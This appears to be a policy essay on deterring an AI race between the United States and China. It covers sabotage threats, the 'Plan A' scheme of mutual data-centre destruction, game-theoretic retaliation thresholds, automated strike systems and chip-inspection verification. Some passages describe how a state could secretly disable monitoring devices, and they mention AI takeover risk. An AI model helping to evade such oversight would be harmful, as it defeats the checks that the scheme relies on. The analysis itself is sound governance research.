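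One difficulty is deciding when to act. A missile launch is a single event, but a leading state can add chips and lengthen training runs gradually, leaving its rivals no obvious moment to intervene. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none ever would. But vagueness also makes mistakes more likely. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a warning that a long, ambiguous period before AGI would raise the risk of miscalculation.

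Rivals also have to see what they are threatening, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal acknowledges. For people who favour deterrence by sabotage, Delaney suggests keeping data centres below the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can look inside and stop a project without missiles. But weaker security also makes models easier to steal, and in Gan's model faster copying shortens the time a leader can safely pause.

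Sabotage might not gain much time either. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010 but only delayed Iran's programme. An AI developer could move underground or spread its training over many sites. This would be slow and expensive, as Delaney points out, and most computing power is currently in large data centres that are fairly easy to damage. But if the first attacks failed, China would have to choose between giving up and attacking more violently.

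Some RAND researchers would rather make attacks less urgent than rely on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose deterring AI-fuelled conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubts the whole sabotage proposal.

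An agreement could remove some of these problems by defining a violation in advance and giving each side inspectors. Delaney thinks even a stand-off that began without a treaty would need verification to last, because without it each side would feel pressure to break out first.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes mutual assured compute destruction as a version of the 2025 proposal. The main difference is that both sides prepare for the destruction together. Under Plan A, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they received regular coded messages from the other country.

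Each country would keep an agreed reserve of chips that its rival could not easily destroy. The reserves would match what each country had before the deal, so if the deal collapsed, both would return to roughly where they started, at least in hardware.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, explains the reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If China had to fire missiles at data centres in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, that could easily start a world war. If the data centres were in Mongolia, Chinese troops could simply move in, and the American staff would presumably destroy the chips first to keep China from taking them. He wants the arrangement to be an "off-ramp" from a world war, although he accepts that it could still lead to one.

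Another Plan A author argues that placing the data centres far from the rival would make it more likely that the two sides would fight over them, that one side would hold on to its own, and that both would decide destroying them wasn't worth the trouble.

The host countries would also have to agree. One reader Zvi quotes can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. Kokotajlo would accept other hosts and expects some countries to want the role, because it would give them power over the chips. But the parties would then have to negotiate over who else may destroy the chips.

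### Would the injured side carry out the threat?

Suppose the United States breaks the agreement and China finds out. China can destroy the American data centres, knowing that it will lose its own, or it can keep its own and race. In his critique for Forethought, Davidson says this choice is his biggest worry about the plan. The economic loss from destruction would be certain and immediate. Destruction might also fail to restore the balance, because the United States could copy its improved models and methods to a safe place before the data centres were destroyed.

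The nuclear comparison is discouraging, because a country that retaliates after a nuclear attack has already suffered the worst and so has less to lose by responding. A country that finds a treaty violation still has a working economy, and would have to sacrifice part of it to respond. Davidson points out that the equivalent of nuclear stability would be neither side destroying the other's data centres for fear of losing its own. Plan A instead needs each side to be willing to destroy the other's data centres after a violation, even if it loses its own.

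The choice can be written as a game with two steps. First one government decides whether to cheat, and then the other decides whether to destroy or race. Let r be the chance that a fast race ends in extinction, and s the chance if both sides go back to their reserves and race more slowly. V is the value to the injured government of surviving the fast race, and V′ the value of surviving the slower one, before counting the economic loss from destruction, L. Extinction is worth 0. The injured government should destroy if:

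(1 − s)(V′ − L) > (1 − r)V

Suppose, for illustration, that a world the government leads is worth 1 and a world its rival leads is worth 0.5. Because the rival cheated and has a head start, the government has only a 30 per cent chance of winning the fast race, so V is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Suppose also that destruction leaves the government's chance of winning unchanged but makes both outcomes worth 0.2 less to it, and that the slower race has a 30 per cent risk of extinction. Destruction is then worth 0.7 × (0.65 − 0.2) = 0.315. If the fast race has an 80 per cent risk of extinction, racing is worth only 0.13, so the government chooses destruction. If that risk is 40 per cent, racing is worth 0.39, so the government keeps its data centres.

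The table shows how dangerous the injured government must think a fast race is before destruction becomes the better choice.

| Loss from destruction (L) | Its chance of winning stays at 30% | Its chance falls to 20% | Its chance rises to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 35% | 41% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 57% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 89% | 68% |

The reserves make the American threat more credible than the Chinese one. Davidson notes that the reserves would be split as they were before the deal, with 80 per cent for the United States, 8 per cent for China and 12 per cent for everyone else. Destroying the data centres in 2040 would therefore cut China's compute from more than half of America's to a tenth, which puts China in the third column of the table and the United States in the last.

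For the first step, suppose keeping the agreement is worth 0.675 to each side, as in the example with Carlsmith's figures. A side that cheats and expects no punishment has a 70 per cent chance of winning the race, so cheating is worth 0.85 × (1 − r). That is more than 0.675 only if the cheat thinks r is below about 21 per cent. With a loss of 0.2 and no change in its prospects, the injured side carries out its threat only if it thinks r is above 52 per cent. If the two governments have the same estimate of r, the threat makes no difference, because whenever cheating is attractive the injured side would not retaliate. The threat matters only when the potential cheat thinks r is below about 21 per cent and the other side thinks it is above 52 per cent.

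Suppose the cheat thinks every path carries only a 10 per cent risk. Cheating is then worth 0.765 if the other side races and 0.585 if it destroys the cheat's data centres at a loss of 0.2 to each side, so the cheat is deterred only if it expects at least a 50 per cent chance of destruction. If the loss is 0.5, a 20 per cent chance is enough. This partly supports Kokotajlo's view that it is good that the loss would be huge, because governments would otherwise threaten each other's chips over tariffs. But a huge loss also makes the cheated government less willing to carry out its threat, as the last row of the table shows.

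Kokotajlo describes how the threat might fail. After several years, a new American president favours faster AI, and companies say that progress in alignment has made superintelligence safe. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and are "too chicken to blow up the data centres". Kokotajlo argues that even this would be much better than the present, because the world would have had years to study the danger, and governments that were really frightened would still act. His argument depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his main worry about Plan A is that regulators won't.

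### More to destroy, and less time

The loss would grow with the AI economy. Davidson argues that destroying data centres wouldn't be enough, because a cheat could quickly rebuild them if it kept its chip factories, and could rebuild the factories if it kept its robots. Plan A therefore puts factories and robots in special zones that the rival can also destroy. By then they would make up most of the physical economy. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, and Davidson expects far stronger pressure against destroying most of the economy.

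With so many chips, an intelligence explosion might be over before inspectors could detect it, if they needed several days. A cheat would also prepare, perhaps by tampering with the monitoring equipment, secretly disabling the mechanism that lets its rival shut down the cheat's chips, and sending troops to hold its data centres. It could even plan to destroy its rival's data centres as soon as the rival noticed the cheating.

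Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs in real time, so that rival companies and governments could spot a dangerous project immediately instead of waiting for a monthly audit. This should work well against a company that breaks the rules openly on a monitored site, but less well against a government that can falsify the logs. Davidson suggests keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centres abroad, and training AI systems everywhere to refuse to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He admits that the second measure is tricky, because the people who strengthen the monitoring have to look for the same weaknesses.

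Delay also makes the injured government less willing to act. The 52 per cent threshold in the table rises to 63 per cent if there is only an even chance that destruction will come in time, and if a late attempt causes the economic loss but leaves the danger and the odds of the fast race unchanged.

Two powers can each threaten to destroy all of the other's new compute, but with three, each has to trust one rival to restrain another. Suppose Europe catches up, and puts some of its data centres within China's reach and the others within America's. The United States could no longer stop a European breakout without China's help. Davidson warns that China and Europe could even break out together.

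### Letting machines decide

To overcome hesitation, Davidson tentatively suggests that, as the overhang grows, governments program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. A president's doubts would then no longer weaken the threat, and data centres could be destroyed within minutes of detection.

But false alarms would become much more dangerous. If such a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of destroying the data centres by mistake within a year, and a 31 per cent chance within ten years. If real violations happened in 2 per cent of years and the system caught nearly all of them, almost two-thirds of its attacks would be mistakes. Keeping the ten-year risk below 1 per cent would require no more than about one error in a thousand years. Nobody could test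 for such a low error rate in advance, and a hostile group might fake a violation.

A later comment in the critical review of *AI 2040* compares detecting a dangerous advance in AI with detecting a missile launch. Radar stations can detect missiles, and each side knows the other can too. Nuclear warning systems have produced false alarms even though a launch is easy to define. A dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to a panel of experts who often disagree. The reviewer asks how well nuclear deterrence would have worked if such a panel had to decide whether missiles were in the air.

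An automatic system would have to reduce that disagreement to a rule. It could do this for some violations, such as running far more chips than the treaty allows or cutting off inspectors. A rule that distinguishes banned experiments from permitted safety research would be much harder to write, and a cheat would have a strong incentive to choose violations that the rule misses.

### When the threat becomes a reason to strike

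A government might also use the power to destroy chips for purposes other than enforcing the agreement. The reviewer imagines a case in which China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's does. China could then gain by crippling both economies, even if nobody had violated the agreement. China might also refuse to sign for fear that an unstable American president would cut off its chips.

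The reserves could similarly tempt the United States to strike first. Suppose again that the agreement is worth 0.675 while it holds and 0.375 if it collapses into a fast race, in which the two sides have even odds and the risk of extinction is 50 per cent. If the United States destroys the compute first, and its larger reserve gives it an 80 per cent chance of winning the slower race, the result is worth 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.49. Striking first is then the better choice if it thinks the agreement is more than 62 per cent likely to collapse. One of Plan A's authors estimates that likelihood at 50 per cent, which isn't far below the threshold.

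If the reserves instead left the two sides with even odds, the United States would strike first only if it thought a collapse was more than 97 per cent likely. The parties could get closer to even odds by adjusting the reserves as China caught up. But the original split protects America's lead, and the United States might not sign without that protection.

A surprise attack on exposed bombers can stop them from retaliating, but a country that loses its data centres can still stop sending codes to its rival's chips or send troops to seize them. This discourages a first strike, because neither side can save its own data centres by destroying the other's first, as long as the country attacked can retaliate without the chips it has lost. A cheat with much more capable AI might find a way to disable these means of retaliation, which is another reason detection has to be fast.

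The threat is therefore most likely to close a window of vulnerability early in an agreement. At that stage an intelligence explosion would still take months, the new data centres would be a small part of the economy, and the reserves would be close to the current balance of power. As chips accumulate, an intelligence explosion would get faster and destroying the data centres would cost more. If China also catches up, the United States would have more to gain from returning to the old balance of power. The threat would be weakest in the late 2030s, when Plan A would depend on it most.

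## Who is exposed when only some comply, and can inspection protect them?

A government can punish a violation only if it finds out about it, which usually takes inspectors. But inspectors also see things that would help their own side in a war, so governments often keep them out. And a slowdown can leave one party worse off even if no one breaks a rule.

### Four kinds of unequal compliance

The most obvious kind of partial compliance is secret cheating by a member of the agreement. The classic example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. Parties that keep their word may not know that they are exposed.

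Two sincere governments may also differ in how well they enforce the same rule. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that China can direct companies, land and electricity but is poorly suited to independent audits and truthful disclosure. The United States, he argues, has stronger legal institutions but can't reorganise private companies quickly. He thinks Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths.

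Even if American and Chinese regulators missed the same share of their countries' compute, more would go undetected in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. If American regulators overlooked 1 per cent of the compute in their country, Chinese regulators would have to overlook about 7 per cent of theirs to miss the same amount.

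States outside the agreement expose all its members and can give one of them a pretext to leave, as French nuclear tests did in 1961. Plan A would start with the United States and China and then, according to Rodriguez and Cox, add every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Astral Codex Ten treats these countries as near-observers that would follow the rules in return for data centres and a share of the wealth. Friedman objects that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have leverage and would bargain over exemptions and security guarantees. The supply chain supports both views. A single Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so outsiders would struggle to build a rival industry, but the agreement could hardly work without the Dutch.

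Finally, a member can catch up by doing exactly what the agreement allows. Inspectors can't help with that, because there is nothing to detect.

### What inspectors must and must not see

Arming is expensive for both sides, so rivals should often prefer an agreement to limit it. They rarely sign one, and the usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman reply that a government could remove that fear by letting its rival look everywhere, but refuses because the same access could help the rival to attack.

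Under an agreement that relies on inspection, inspectors must therefore be likely enough to detect cheating that it isn't worthwhile. But they must not learn so much that their own government would do better to attack than to keep the agreement.

The earlier example of a nuclear programme shows how the two requirements can conflict. State A's chance of winning a war falls from 80 to 60 per cent once state B has a bomb, each side loses 5 per cent of what is at stake by fighting, and B has a 20 per cent chance of success each year. A 25 per cent chance of detection is then enough to deter B, provided that inspection reveals nothing else.

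Now suppose that what inspectors see raises A's chance of winning by g. A can get 0.75 + g by attacking. B can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 0.35 if it succeeds and 0.15 if it doesn't, or 0.19 on average. No division of the stakes can satisfy both sides if these add up to more than 1:

0.75 + g + 0.19 ≤ 1

So inspection may raise A's chance of winning by at most 6 percentage points. The table assumes that this military advantage grows in proportion to the chance of detection.

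| Rise in A's chance of winning if inspectors could catch everything | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | Yes |
| 5 points | 29% | 100% | Yes |
| 10 points | 33% | 60% | Yes |
| 15 points | 40% | 40% | Barely |
| 20 points | 50% | 30% | No |

The second column rises because keeping A from attacking takes a larger share, which leaves less to reward B for complying. Faster programmes make the conflict worse. If B has a 30 per cent yearly chance of success, a deal becomes impossible once full inspection would give A more than about 7 points. In Gan's model, extra monitoring only raises the price of an agreement, but here it can make an agreement impossible.

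### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had good reason to doubt that Iraq had suspended them. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and concealed most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

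Inspectors would have had to search the palaces where Saddam lived and question the office that both concealed the weapons programmes and ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites of this kind, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

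Coe and Vaynman argue that full access for inspectors would have satisfied the United States and prevented the 2003 war. Their evidence that such access could work is that investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and established that it had no weapons of mass destruction. But those investigators worked after the government had fallen. And if the United States wanted Saddam gone, it might have kept trying to remove him even after he proved that he was disarmed.

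Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not aircraft or armies. Factories could quickly switch from making civil aircraft to making bombers, so only close inspection could have verified a limit on aircraft. The Allies had made such inspections work in defeated Germany, but Britain would not accept them at home. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen. Ministers worried that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Inspection can therefore weaken a country by what it reveals to allies as well as enemies.

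Satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missile silos without entering each other's territory. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with the success of the first strategic arms talks, after a similar proposal had failed in 1964. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to track from space. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right.

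The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations from this system, but considered it good enough.

Soviet political leaders dropped their objection to inspections after deciding that the military was mostly using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. This complicates the theory because it suggests that a government may call inspection dangerous when it would only be embarrassing. Historians reading official papers may find it hard to tell the difference, and so may the rival government during negotiations.

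### Why upheaval can help

Domestic upheaval may partly explain why rivals agree in one year and not in another, which the danger of inspection doesn't explain. Vaynman (2026) thinks upheaval can lead to an agreement in two ways. States that used to rely on informal understandings may hedge by signing an agreement with light monitoring, while states that had expected to be deceived may take a calculated risk on one with intensive inspection. The 1987 treaty seems to fit the second pattern, since Mikhail Gorbachev had become the Soviet leader two years earlier.

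An AI slowdown would probably need the second kind of agreement, because a single hidden violation might be decisive. The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline and some general statements. If they built on these gradually, they might end up with too little inspection to protect either country. A new leader in one country might make more intrusive terms acceptable, but the next leader could just as easily end them.

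### Checking data centres without learning their secrets

Inspectors of an AI agreement would check that known data centres were doing only what their owners declared, and would look for undeclared ones. A leading data centre contains customers' data, perhaps military work, and the weights of valuable models (the numbers a model learns in training). By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a civilian site in a country with a free press is the safest to open, and a military site in a closed country is the most dangerous.

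*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes one of Plan A's alternative scenarios, in which the talks break down because China insists on verifying compliance itself and the United States won't admit Chinese inspectors.

Monitoring hardware could do for chips what the sensor did for missiles. A device might confirm that chips are serving customers rather than training a new model, or that a company trained a model as it declared, without revealing the code or the data. In the first year of Plan A, each side fits the other's data centres with devices that check for new training. Astral Codex Ten expects developing the technology to take one or two years. Friedman is less optimistic because, by the plan's own assessment, core work on inspection and reliable reporting hasn't started or is behind schedule. He adds that the parties would still have to trust the devices, the initial declarations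 and whoever decides what counts as a violation.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If six checks each had a 30 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, together they would catch it 88 per cent of the time. But if all six relied on the same list of chips, falsifying that list could defeat them all.

Plan A also leaves inspectors less to steal, because companies have to publish how they train their models. Publishing this makes inspection safer for everyone, but it also reduces the leading country's lead.

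Knowing what chips are doing is harder than counting them. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and disclose what share of their compute goes to research on new capabilities. In their example, a slowdown cuts that share from 66 to 20 per cent. They conclude that the basic scheme couldn't verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much reason to mislead, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of a company's compute, a company allowed to use 20 per cent for such research might be using 26 per cent.

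### How many chips could a country hide?

Plan A's estimates of hidden compute start from sales records. In Hamamoto's account of the scenario, companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s are the first to declare them. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100s. Auditors can't trace about 1 per cent of sales, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. They find half of the missing compute with satellite images. Governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who comes forward about the remaining 0.5 per cent.

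These numbers imply a world total of about 280 million H100-equivalents, so 0.5 per cent is about 1.4 million. That is close to the AI Futures Project's median estimate that China could divert 1.5 million. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of chips that governments could track at 98.5 per cent, which leaves 1.5 per cent untracked. That is slightly more than in the scenario, where each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

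These are all estimates for an audit that nobody has attempted. They depend on the fact that few companies make AI chips, sellers usually know their customers, and large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the relevant compute is in large data centres that their owners could declare.

The estimates are probably least reliable for chips that one government can control from the factory to the data centre. Nvidia's records don't cover chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes, so inspectors would need access to Chinese records or the factory itself. But some of the untraced chips no longer work, and smugglers' customers may have no ties to any government.

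Audit errors at declared data centres could matter as much as hidden data centres. If China has a tenth of the world's compute and auditors can be wrong about 6 per cent of it, China could misuse about 0.6 per cent of the world total without moving any chips. At the same error rate, the United States could misuse more than 4 per cent, although most discussion of cheating concerns China.

Counting chips also protects the parties only while dangerous AI requires a great many chips. Astral Codex Ten warns that agreements of this kind will become impossible once a university's computers are enough to train such a system. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario, a commenter imagined that American and Chinese researchers, working in each other's laboratories, discovered an extremely efficient method. Both governments could then use it in secret, and the agreement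 would survive only if each feared the technology enough to leave it alone.

### Leaving in the open

Inspection can't stop a member from leaving. But a government that expels inspectors reveals at once that something is wrong, which reduces what it can gain.

Suppose a government needs 12 months to build a decisive system, and its rival needs 2 months to restart its programme. If the government works in secret and the rival finds out after 8 months, the rival resumes work 10 months behind. If inspectors make secrecy impossible, the government has to leave the agreement openly, and the rival resumes work only 2 months behind.

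Coe and Vaynman conclude that rivals could always make a deal if inspection were perfect and gave away no military secrets, even when one side could arm quickly and the other could respond only slowly. A breakout would then go exactly as it would have without the agreement, so the slower side would lose nothing by signing.

That conclusion holds only if the agreement doesn't make a breakout faster. If chips that accumulate during a pause cut the time a breakout takes from 12 months to 1, a government that leaves openly will finish before its rival has restarted. Inspection reduces the defector's lead, but the defector may still finish first.

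### Catching up within the rules

Davidson's other big worry in his critique for Forethought is that Plan A would strengthen China even if China never cheated. China would get the published algorithms and more than half as much compute as the United States. If the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the other's data centres, China would be much more likely to win the race than it is today. Destroying the data centres would restore the American advantage in chips, but China would keep its knowledge of algorithms and probably of chipmaking.

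Davidson fears that a decisive Chinese victory would probably leave one dictator ruling the world. He still calls this objection "far from decisive" because he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

The answer to his objection is that China needs a reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would favour China because it is losing the race. But Friedman thinks the terms China would like most are the ones the United States is most likely to reject, while China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Better inspection can't solve this, because the two sides disagree about who should gain.

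Illustrative numbers show when both governments could accept the deal. Suppose again that each government values a world it leads at 1, a world its rival leads at 0.5, and extinction at 0. It values shared influence between 0.5 and 1, in proportion to its share. Suppose also that the deal has an even chance of lasting and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe if it does. If the deal collapses, the race that follows is as dangerous as a race today, which the United States thinks it would have an 80 per cent chance of winning. The table shows how high each government must put the risk of racing before it prefers the deal.

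| American and Chinese influence while the deal holds | If the deal collapses | United States | China, if it expects to win a race 20% of the time | China, if it expects to win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80:20 | Today's race resumes | 5% | 5% | 24% |
| 60:40 | Today's race resumes | 16% | Any risk | 11% |
| 50:50 | The two sides race as equals | 32% | Any risk | 5% |

If both governments put the risk at 20 per cent, and China thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, China rejects the first deal, the United States rejects the third, and both accept the second. So if both governments take the danger seriously, Friedman's dilemma is real for some terms but not all. If the United States thought a world led by China would be as bad as extinction, its threshold would rise to 29 per cent for the second deal and 57 per cent for the third.

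The second deal works because it rewards China for as long as the agreement lasts and gives it something to lose by cheating, without strengthening it much for a later race. Plan A's chip reserves are meant to preserve the old balance in a similar way, but its published research does not. If a deal collapsed, the United States could stop sharing revenue or access to AI services, but it could not take back methods that Chinese researchers had already learned.
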